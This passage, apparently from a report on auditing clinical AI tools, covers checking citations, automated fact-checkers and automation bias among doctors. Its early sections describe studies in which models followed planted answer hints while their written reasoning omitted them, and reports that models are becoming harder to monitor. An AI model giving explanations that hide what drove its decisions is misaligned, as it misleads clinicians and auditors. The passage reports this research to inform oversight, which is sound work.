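The medical results are worse, though they come from a small test. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 exam questions. When the hint was wrong, the three models chose the hinted option in 74 to 85 per cent of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of the wrong-hint cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. Changing the position of the correct answer, which had misled the models of 2023, had almost no effect. *A rubric landscape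 for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes the study's deletion test as the closest yet to a clinical test of faithfulness, but notes that it was small and limited to multiple-choice questions. Clinicians do not prescribe by choosing from five listed options, and real charts rarely contain such a direct instruction.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models' explanations can be unfaithful even on ordinary questions with no planted hints. When models were asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, they sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. An auditor can run the same check on a dosing tool by asking it to compare two doses in both orders.

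### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a missing hint may show only that the reasoning is incomplete, since any short text leaves out most of what a model computes. When they replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots, the answer changed in many cases, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it never mentioned the hint. For one small model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the professor's opinion was close to 90 per cent. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was hidden in the question's metadata.

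A model's silence about a hint doesn't make the rest of its reasoning false, but the omission does much the same damage to a decision audit, whatever it is called. If each attempt independently has a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, 16 attempts will produce at least one mention about 89 per cent of the time, but a decision record contains only one attempt. If that attempt leaves out the hint, the investigator reads about weight and kidney function and doesn't learn that an old note in the chart determined the dose.

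A model's written reasoning is better evidence of how it decided when the model needs that reasoning to reach its answer. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, its reasoning almost always showed that it had used the clue. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such influences significantly more often than other models. So the steps of a long dose calculation are better evidence than a paragraph justifying a diagnosis that the model could have made without writing out its reasoning.

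That advantage may be shrinking. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), one reason is that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

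An alternative is to translate the model's internal activity into text. Lindsey's team said in December 2026 that this was proving workable and that Anthropic already based some of its monitors on such tools, but that they were not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One language model describes the numbers inside the examined model, and another tries to recover those numbers from the description alone. Training rewards accurate recovery but does not explicitly require the description to be faithful, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods. A hospital that rents a model usually can't see its internal numbers, so it would need the provider to run the tool.

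### Readable models, validation or fault-finding

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A separate explanation can't match an opaque model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it misdescribes the model in the other 10 per cent. She also argued that opaque models aren't necessarily more accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful measurements.

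Her argument works well for treatment recommendations based on a few such measurements. The sepsis model above is equivalent to a formula in which *L* and *A* are 1 if lactate and age are high and 0 if they aren't:

risk = 0.1 + 0.2*L* + 0.1*A* + 0.2*LA*.

A doctor can see from the formula that the combination of the two inputs adds 0.2 beyond their separate effects, which the Shapley values had split between them. The formula may still be wrong, but the doctor can ask what evidence supports the 0.2.

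Readable rules are harder to use for inspecting vials, because they need measurements such as the width and darkness of a spot and may miss a faint crack that a learned model would catch. If the readable rule misses 3 cracked vials in 100 and the learned model misses 1, using the readable rule sends two more cracked vials per 100 to patients. Rudin's group has built image models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but a reviewer must still trust the learned measure of similarity.

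Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam took a different view in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. They argued that current methods can't reliably explain a decision about an individual patient, and that thorough validation is a more direct way to establish that a model is safe. As Afolabi and colleagues summarise the concern, attributions show which inputs mattered but not what the model learned about them, and this can create misplaced trust. (Whether explanations help clinicians to notice errors is a separate question.)

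Validation suits the vial inspector because a manufacturer can test it on vials known to be cracked. Validation is weaker for the dosing tool because a test may include too few dialysis patients, and because an investigator can't learn from test results why one patient received 180 milligrams.

Explanations can still be used to look for faults, a use Ghassemi and her co-authors also accept. At the packaging site where deviations were rated too low, attributing each rating to the words in the report might have shown that the absence of "sterile" was lowering the ratings. If a heat map keeps highlighting the corner of the image instead of the vial, an engineer can cover the corner and see whether the classifications change. Bolla and colleagues recommend treating a model's explanations as "hypotheses about reasoning rather than evidence of reasoning". A strange explanation is a good reason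 to investigate. Unfaithful explanations usually look sensible too, so a sensible explanation is a poor reason to stop investigating.

Rudin's demand for interpretable models is reasonable for most treatment tools with a few well-understood inputs, and the provider should have to justify using a less readable model. For vial inspection, auditors should rely mainly on validation and use heat maps to find faults that the test set missed.

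An investigator examining a single decision can often change the input and rerun the model instead of relying on its explanation. Running the sepsis model again with normal lactate gives 0.2, a result she can establish without any attribution. For the dosing tool, she could run the case 300 times as recorded and 300 times without the old note in the chart. Suppose the tool recommends 180 milligrams nine times with the note and never without it. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in 250 times, so she has good evidence that the note affected the dose, whatever reasoning the tool wrote.

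## How can the facts in an AI recommendation be checked?

An investigator can check whether a statement is true without knowing why the model wrote it. Suppose the dosing tool writes at one o'clock: "The patient weighs 60 kilograms and her kidney function is normal. The hospital guideline recommends 3 milligrams per kilogram once a day, so give 180 milligrams." A doctor reads this at three. Each of the four claims in the text needs a different check.

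| Claim | Where to check it | Result at three o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| She weighs 60 kilograms | Today's entry from the ward scales | Supported |
| Her kidney function is normal | The laboratory's own system | Out of date: the laboratory corrected its noon report at two |
| The guideline recommends 3 milligrams per kilogram | The current edition | Supported, but only for patients with normal kidneys |
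| 3 × 60 = 180 | A calculator | Correct |

Only one claim failed its check, but the dose depends on it. The recommendation also omits another drug the patient takes, which can damage the kidneys. Checking the four claims would not reveal this, so someone has to look for omissions separately.

### Splitting the text and searching the record

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) automates much of this work for summaries of hospital stays. It uses an LLM to split a summary into short claims, searches the patient's record for relevant facts, and then uses the LLM to judge whether those facts support each claim.

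Splitting sentences into short claims matters because one sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one. Splitting also leaves less text that cannot be checked. In summaries written by doctors, 19.8 per cent of sentences were fragments, instructions or other text that nobody could mark true or false, compared with 0.4 per cent of the short claims that the LLM made from the same summaries. But splitting can also introduce errors. The LLM took a sentence that listed several tests and findings and produced the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes, which a heart scan cannot show.

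VeriFact labels a claim "supported" if the record backs all of it, and "not supported" if the record contradicts it or backs only part of it. It labels a claim "not addressed" if the record doesn't mention it, either because the model invented the claim or because nobody wrote the fact down. In one AI-written summary, the patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nurses' notes, staff had inserted it for a procedure. A checker that confirmed only that the patient had a breathing tube would have missed the wrong reason.

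VeriFact treats the record as correct, so if a doctor copied an old diagnosis into the chart by mistake, the software will confirm any summary that repeats that diagnosis.

### Four ways a citation can fail

A cited source may not exist, may not support the claim, may be out of date, or may apply only to a different kind of case.

Invented sources are the easiest errors to detect, because a reader can check whether the cited document exists. They are also becoming rare in tools that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which search a collection of documents and give the passages they find to an LLM. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence, a RAG tool for clinicians, returned for 150 prompts. The study confirmed no fabricated references and found three attribution errors, but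 it did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims.

However, RAG doesn't stop a model from citing references it didn't retrieve. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, checked a subset of such references from two older models. They could not verify the existence of 13.3 per cent of those from GPT-4o and 77.2 per cent of those from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

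A genuine paper may now rely on a source that doesn't exist. *Fabricated citations*, an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, found made-up references throughout the peer-reviewed literature. Their rate has risen more than twelvefold since 2023, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. Auditors should therefore trace important claims back to the original trial or measurement.

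Real sources that don't support the claim are a much bigger problem. An early study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, introduced a checker called SourceCheckup and found that between 50 and 90 per cent of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. Those models are now obsolete, but newer systems have the same problem. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on biomedical research questions and checked 4,649 citations to real documents. It found that 37.4 per cent fully supported the claim, 46.7 per cent supported part of it, and 15.9 per cent were the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the last figure at 10.6 per cent. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that an automated checker found support for 47.1 per cent of 12,175 statements with direct citations in Google's AI Overviews on medical questions.

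Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models 222 questions based on American heart and diabetes guidelines, and told them to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0 per cent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent. The best model fully supported 78.3 per cent of its claims. In one partly supported answer, a model advised a pregnant woman to start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks, but the quotation recommended the aspirin without saying when to start. The researchers found full support for 85.1 per cent of Opus 5's claims in the guideline sections it had read. Some of these failures are therefore less serious than they sound, because the evidence existed but the model hadn't shown it to the reader. A busy clinician reading the aspirin answer would still have had to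 search for the starting week or take it on trust.

Other mismatches are real errors. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote that 400 milligrams was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose to measure how the body handles the drug. The cited study did not address whether the dose was safe, but a reader who checked only the drug and the dose would have found that both matched.

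Doctors' opinions of a tool's sources are a poor substitute for checking them. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 specialists compare answers from OpenEvidence and three general models to 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence at work. The specialists did not know which tool had produced each answer. OpenEvidence did best on all five measures, and its largest lead was on source quality, where its wins exceeded its losses by 38.8 percentage points. But in the main analysis, the specialists saw the answers without their citations. They spent a median of 127 seconds on each comparison, which leaves little time to open papers. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, and only 1.2 per cent of the doctors it contacted completed it. A study in *Nature Medicine* ranked general models above OpenEvidence,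 and Spichak (2026) reports that the company's co-founder objected to what he called data contamination. Neither ranking shows how often a source supports the claim beside it.

An outdated source can pass every check described so far. If a hospital lowered its recommended dose in June, a claim taken from the May edition still has a real source that fully supports it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would not detect this. Simple software can, by recording the edition and date of every source and comparing them with the issuer's current list. Patient records can also mislead, because an error that staff corrected in a new note often remains in an old one. Chung and colleagues found no clear benefit from giving VeriFact's judge the time of each note, which suggests that it made little use of this information. A hospital should therefore use ordinary code to select the latest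 laboratory result instead of asking a language model to identify it.

Finally, a source can be current and correct but irrelevant to the patient. The guideline in the dosing example applied only to people with normal kidneys. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) includes test cases constructed to have this problem. In one, a claim about the cancer drug olaparib as part of first treatment is paired with good results from a trial in patients who had relapsed. Geography can matter too, as in *Promise or Precaution*, for which eleven clinicians in six countries tried OpenEvidence. Results of searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than results from elsewhere. To check whether a source applies, a reviewer has to write down whom it covers (age, stage of disease, kidney function, country) and compare this with the patient.

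A single trial often produces several papers, so several sources can also amount to one piece of evidence. Krishna and colleagues tested whether models count such papers as separate confirmation. GPT-5.5 correctly identified which of two papers came from an independent trial in all 10 attempts for each of three medical topics. But in a separate task that required weighing the evidence, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent support in all five attempts for each topic. On two further topics, it made this error in four attempts out of five, and an instruction to group papers by trial removed it. The experiment was small, but the precaution takes very little effort because registered trials have identification numbers that software can compare.

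### Looking for what is missing

To find an omission, the checker needs a list of what the recommendation should contain, and someone should prepare it before reading the output. Kim and colleagues derived lists of 1,924 essential facts from expert answers to 200 medical questions. Eighteen medical experts then traced these facts through the system, making 80,482 judgements about the passages it retrieved, the references it cited and the answers it wrote.

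Only 21.8 per cent of the passages retrieved by the search were relevant, and for 31 per cent of questions none were. One search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy. When the search missed an essential fact, the models often left it out, even if they would have included it without retrieval. Llama included 46.7 per cent of such facts without retrieval and 39.4 per cent with it. Retrieval also reduced the share of GPT-4o's answers that were entirely factual, from 68 to 62 per cent. A better search helped the weaker models, but GPT-5.4 was still about one percentage point less accurate with it than with no retrieval. A hospital that adds a document search to make a tool easier to audit should therefore test whether the search has made the tool's advice worse.

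A checklist misses errors that its writer did not expect. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in AI-written medical answers, such as a wrong dose or an invented study, and scored the original and altered answers against the checklists that medical benchmarks use. The scores often stayed the same. In the main example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored nearly as well as the safe one. Criteria that named a specific fact worked best, so "states the maximum daily dose as 4 grams" is a more useful criterion than "gives safe dosing advice".

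For the dosing tool, the list could require the latest kidney result, allergies, interacting drugs and the date of the next blood test. If the software makes each of these a compulsory field, anyone can see when one has been left blank.

### The arithmetic of an automated checker

Checking every claim by hand is slow. For VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours assessing 13,290 statements. Each statement received three verdicts, so each verdict took about 2.4 minutes on average. At that speed, checking 1,000 claims once would take about 40 hours.

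Suppose 20 of those 1,000 claims are wrong, and an automated checker catches 90 per cent of the wrong claims but also flags 5 per cent of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Correct claims | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27 per cent, are real errors. The checker is still useful, because a person can review 67 claims in under three hours, and only about 0.2 per cent of the claims that pass are wrong, compared with 2 per cent of all claims. If 200 of the claims were wrong, 82 per cent of the flags would be real errors, but the checker would miss 20 others. A supplier that tests its checker on text full of mistakes will therefore report a much higher share of real errors among the flags than a hospital will see.

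False alarms also accumulate within a recommendation. A recommendation with ten claims, all correct, has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent, chance of at least one flag. Staff who see so many false alarms may begin to dismiss them.

The flag rate is not the error rate either. The checker flagged 6.7 per cent of claims when only 2 per cent were wrong. An auditor who knows the checker's own error rates can correct for this:

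true error rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate),

which here is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2 per cent. When errors are this rare, small mistakes in the assumed false-alarm rate have a large effect. With an assumed rate of 6 per cent instead of 5, the estimate falls to 0.8 per cent.

Overall agreement is a poor measure for a checker, as accuracy is for a vial inspector, because it can favour one that never flags anything. Chung and colleagues nevertheless rely on it when they describe VeriFact as better than the average clinician at this task. On short claims from AI-written summaries, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict 88.8 per cent of the time, while individual clinicians agreed with one another 88.5 per cent of the time. These figures are not comparable, because two clinicians who are each right 94 per cent of the time and err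 independently will agree on only about 89 per cent of yes-or-no questions. Each clinician may therefore have been closer to the combined verdict than VeriFact was.

Agreement among clinicians was also lowest, at about a third, for claims that at least one of them had marked as not supported. These are the claims that matter most to an auditor. Some of that drop is inevitable because the group includes only claims that somebody objected to, but it also means that all three clinicians seldom agreed that a claim was wrong. To measure what share of errors its checker catches, a hospital needs to test it on known errors, such as doses that the hospital has altered on purpose.

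### When the checker shares the author's mistakes

The figure of two missed errors depends on the checker catching 90 per cent of the author's errors, whatever their cause. If ten of the 20 errors instead come from a false claim about a drug that both models learned from similar training data, the checker will approve all ten, catch nine of the others and miss 11 in total. Planted errors won't reveal this weakness, because the checker didn't learn those errors in training.

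VeriFact used a single model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write the AI summaries, split them into claims and judge the claims. Chung and colleagues gave the model different instructions for each job, but a misunderstanding in a summary can still recur when the same model judges the claims. Feng and colleagues had three general models judge the same pairs of answers that the specialists had judged, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked their judges for such favouritism and found none.

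The difference between their tasks may explain this. Feng's judges had to choose the more accurate of two medical answers, which depends heavily on what a model has already learned. Zhang's judge was given only the question, one claim and its quotation, and had to decide whether the quotation covered the claim. Farrow and colleagues similarly found that strong and weak graders differed less when the criteria spelled out the facts. Giving the checker the source text and a narrow question is therefore safer than asking it whether the advice is right. But if the author and the checker use the same search software, both may rely on the same wrong passage.

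Independent sources can expose an error that both the recommending model and the checking model would otherwise accept. To confirm a patient's kidney function, the checker should query the laboratory's system instead of the note that the dosing tool read. Similarly, an AI adviser might report that a transformer's oil has stayed at 65 degrees for six hours. If the sensor is stuck at 65, its log will match the report even when the oil is hotter. A second thermometer would reveal the fault, and so might the record of electrical load, since a large rise in load should have warmed the oil.

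Fixed rules are even more independent, because they don't rely on a model's judgement. Ordinary code can multiply 3 by 60, reject a dose above a maximum, confirm that a trial number exists and search a guideline for a quotation. When Zhang and colleagues ran such a search, it didn't find 31 per cent of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but it found every quotation from Opus 5. A pharmacist can also read a rule and see what it leaves out.

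A rule checks only what its author specified, and a system can satisfy it without becoming more reliable. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* compared six medical research systems, which invented between 2.9 and 36.8 per cent of their references. Adding a step to verify and repair citations raised the best system's citation score from 40.0 to 90.9. A reviewer objected that this showed how easily a system can improve such a score. The objection is fair if the score is meant to measure the quality of the research, but removing references to nonexistent papers is still worthwhile.

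A sensible order is to run the fixed rules first, then have a model compare the remaining claims with their sources, and then send the flagged claims to a person. That person should also review every claim that could seriously harm the patient if wrong, such as the final dose, even if it wasn't flagged.

### Replies to the medicines inspectors

Drug makers have already sent unchecked AI text to a regulator. When an inspection finds deficiencies, the company must explain what went wrong and how it will fix it. According to MHRA's *Use of AI for GXP inspection responses* (2026), a post by the UK medicines regulator, some AI-written replies cited MHRA guidance that does not exist or regulations that did not fit the case. One reply ran to more than 90 pages without addressing the deficiencies.

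The most serious case involved a deficiency that affected patient safety. The AI-written reply contained inaccurate information and invented references, which delayed correction of the underlying problems. Specialists from several fields had to review the reply and search the MHRA's earlier guidance, so a task that normally takes about four hours took more than 20. The MHRA does not name the companies or say how many such replies it has received.

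The MHRA allows companies to use AI for these replies and to choose whether to disclose it. It requires each reply to be accurate and to support its factual claims with evidence. Experienced people must review the reply, and someone with authority must sign it. If a reply doesn't meet these requirements, the MHRA may reject it, inspect the company sooner or refer it to the group that considers regulatory action. ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, describes a similar lack of review that the FDA found at Purolea, a US manufacturer whose quality unit had not checked product specifications written by AI.

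Much of the inspectors' extra work came from confirming that a document did not exist, which can mean searching everything the agency has published. The company could have avoided this by attaching the relevant page of guidance to each claim, because anyone looking for the page would have found that it did not exist.

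## Do people catch wrong AI recommendations?

The doctor in the antibiotic example was the last safeguard between the dosing tool and the patient when she accepted 180 milligrams. Many safeguards depend on a person noticing a bad output. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, makes people less likely to notice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as the doctor did. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when an engineer overlooks a failing transformer because no alarm sounded. Nearly all the trials below concern errors of commission. Omissions are also harder to audit, because an auditor has no output to sample when the system raises no alarm.

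Both kinds of error have happened before. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that a computer misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10 per cent of cases.

### Which errors to count

Average accuracy is a poor measure of reviewers, as it is of vial inspectors. A dosing tool might be wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases. If doctors follow it in 15 of those 20 and get the other 985 cases right, they are 98.5 per cent accurate but miss three quarters of the tool's errors. An auditor therefore needs to know how often people follow the advice when it is wrong.

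Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw the answer and cited passages from CORA, an LLM-based assistant, and could change their answers. Average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

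CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases. The physician had also been wrong in 44 of these, and none of the 44 ended with the right answer. She had been right in the other 48 but gave up her answer in 17 of them. The final decision was therefore correct in only 31 of the 92 cases (34 per cent).

The cited passages seem to have strongly influenced physicians. When they thought a passage supported CORA's wrong answer, they abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive-looking passages at random. But no passage could have proved a wrong answer, and Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians did not reliably distinguish a passage about the right disease or drug from one that proved the point.

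Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested PulmoFoundation, a model that reads images of lung tissue. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once with the model's prediction and once without. Their accuracy was 91.7 per cent with the AI and 83.2 per cent without it. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist was also wrong without the AI, and in the other 12 the pathologist was right without it.

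These counts produce three very different rates:

- Wrong advice apparently turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2 per cent. The figure is low mainly because the model was rarely wrong.
- A wrong prediction became the final diagnosis in 93 of 120 readings, or 77.5 per cent.
- Pathologists who had been right unaided gave way to a wrong prediction in 12 of at most 39 readings (120 minus 81), or at least 31 per cent.

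An auditor should use the 77.5 per cent figure to judge whether human review stops the model's errors. The 31 per cent figure is closer to a measure of automation bias, although some of the 12 changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings a month apart.

Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the same side of 25 per cent, the minimum for a type of genetic test, as the true value. On average, the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentage with the AI. Yet 38 of the 560 assisted assessments changed from right to wrong after a wrong AI estimate, while 29 changed from wrong to right after a correct one.

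Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent, based on 38 assessments in which experts changed a correct answer to follow wrong AI advice. This rate isn't comparable with Chanda's 17 of 48, because its denominator also includes every assessment in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Counting only assessments in which the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong, the rate would be 38 per cent if there were 100 of them and 76 per cent if there were 50.

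On average, these experts moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's, an effect called anchoring. They seldom copied the AI's estimate outright. An expert who would have put a sample at 20 per cent may settle on 30 after seeing an AI estimate of 40. She may feel that she has corrected the AI's overestimate, but her own estimate is still on the wrong side of the threshold.

In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the first 10 suggestions were all correct and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to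 45.5 per cent.

| Study | Wrong outputs | Final answer right anyway | Right answers given up after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 92 of 736 | 34% | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| Guo and colleagues | 120 of 5,264 | 22% | 12 of at most 39 (at least 31%) |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 per reader | 20% to 46%, by experience | Not reported |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | 38, from an unreported total |

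Even the figures in the third column are only roughly comparable. Chanda's physicians had committed to an answer minutes before seeing the AI's suggestion, while Dratsch's radiologists saw it from the start. The tasks also differed in difficulty, and the column counts people as failures even if they would have been wrong without the AI.

Other trials compare groups of doctors and don't count individual changes of mind. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors who know about AI's weaknesses can still be misled. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically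 significant errors, and the group exposed to errors did significantly worse. Training did not make these doctors immune, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Only about 70 per cent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger than the difference between the groups.

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether visual explanations protect clinicians from a systematically biased model. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7 per cent with the biased predictions alone and to 63.9 per cent when the researchers added explanations. The difference was not statistically significant.

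### When review makes results worse

One response to these results is to make people review more carefully, and another is to stop requiring review for some tasks. In an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, adding a doctor to correct it is likely to make care worse.

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that pairing people with AI improved results when the people alone did better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI alone did better. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform medical AI alone. Two of the article's four authors have a commercial interest in the subject: Neal Khosla runs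 an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

Simple arithmetic explains how a competent reviewer can lower accuracy. Let *a* be the share of AI recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that end in a right decision after review, and *f* the share of right ones that end in a wrong decision. Accuracy after review is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

This is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*c* > *af*, or

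*c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

In the lung trial, the displayed prediction was right 97.7 per cent of the time, so *a*/(1 − *a*) is about 43. To be more accurate than the model, pathologists would have had to correct its errors at more than 43 times the rate at which they rejected its right answers for wrong ones. They corrected 26 of its 120 errors (22 per cent) and reached a wrong diagnosis in about 340 of the 5,144 readings where the prediction was right (6.7 per cent), so the ratio was only a little over 3. Their accuracy was 91.7 per cent, while accepting every prediction would have produced 97.7 per cent.

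Chanda's physicians had almost the same ratio. CORA was right in 87.5 per cent of cases, and the physicians' final decisions were right in 82.6 per cent. With a ratio of about 3.2, review improves accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 76 per cent of the time. That figure is not a general limit, because people might behave differently with a worse model. But the calculation shows why a review step that helped with an old model may reduce accuracy with a new, more accurate one.

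A model that does well on some tasks can do poorly on another. When Guo and colleagues used PulmoFoundation outside the trial to predict whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, it wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients who had none. Its good results on four other tasks do not justify letting it make that decision alone.

Other comparisons suggest something similar, though less precisely. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to an LLM. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the physicians with the LLM had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with conventional resources, while the LLM alone scored 16 percentage points above the conventional group. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tested two ways of working together, with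 the AI giving either the first opinion or the second. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reports that both improved on conventional resources. The collaboration did not clearly beat the AI alone, though this does not show that the AI alone was better.

Microsoft's study in *Science* in October 2026 found a much larger gap between AI and doctors. Its system, MAI-DxO, worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard published cases, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. Park (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, relays an objection from TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle the very hard cases. EconoTimes'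 *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation also did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study at a Boston hospital. These results are strong evidence that the AI is better at such cases than a generalist working without AI, but they don't measure how working with a doctor would change its accuracy.

As with the vials, the value of review also depends on how much harm each error does. Review in the lung trial prevented 26 errors and introduced about 340. It would still have been worthwhile if the average error it prevented would have done more than 13 times as much harm as the average error it introduced. That is unlikely when both are similar mistaken cancer diagnoses, but quite possible for a dosing tool whose rare errors include tenfold overdoses, if the reviewer's own mistakes are small adjustments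 to safe doses.

### What a reviewer can still add

Most of these trials gave the reviewer and the model the same case, so they could not measure what reviewers learn from other sources. If a chart mistakenly lists another patient's weight, 60 kilograms, a dosing tool will use that number, but a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient weighs far more. The patient may also tell the doctor that she stopped taking a drug last week. Even a model that is excellent at diagnosis may have no way to discover either fact.

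People may also catch failures that a test set did not contain. The *JAMA* essay acknowledges studies in which physicians matched or exceeded AI, including on cases with atypical features, and adversarial tests in which LLMs behaved unpredictably. Every hospital using the same model shares its flaws, but a reviewer's errors are at least partly independent of them. This advantage shrinks if the reviewer sees the model's answer first, and it may also shrink over the years. Emanuel and his co-authors cite signs that endoscopists lost skill after working with AI, and a reviewer who no longer practises a task will become worse at noticing when the AI gets it wrong.

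Accountability is a separate reason for keeping a person involved. Someone has to answer patients' questions, report suspected faults and stop the system. But a hospital can assign those duties without asking that person to review every recommendation. For a well-tested tool, it could make a pharmacist responsible for the service, have her review unusual cases and a random sample, and let her suspend the tool. If she instead had to approve all 100,000 recommendations a year, she would be formally accountable for decisions she had no time to examine.

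### Making review work better

One remedy is to ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, a researcher reports that people, even physicians, deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. Answering first is only a partial remedy, since the physicians in Chanda's study did so and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers. But keeping the first answer in the decision record also lets an auditor see whether the AI changed the doctor's mind. The doctor has to do the whole task herself, which removes much of the time the AI saves, so a hospital might require this only for dangerous drugs or for a random sample of cases.

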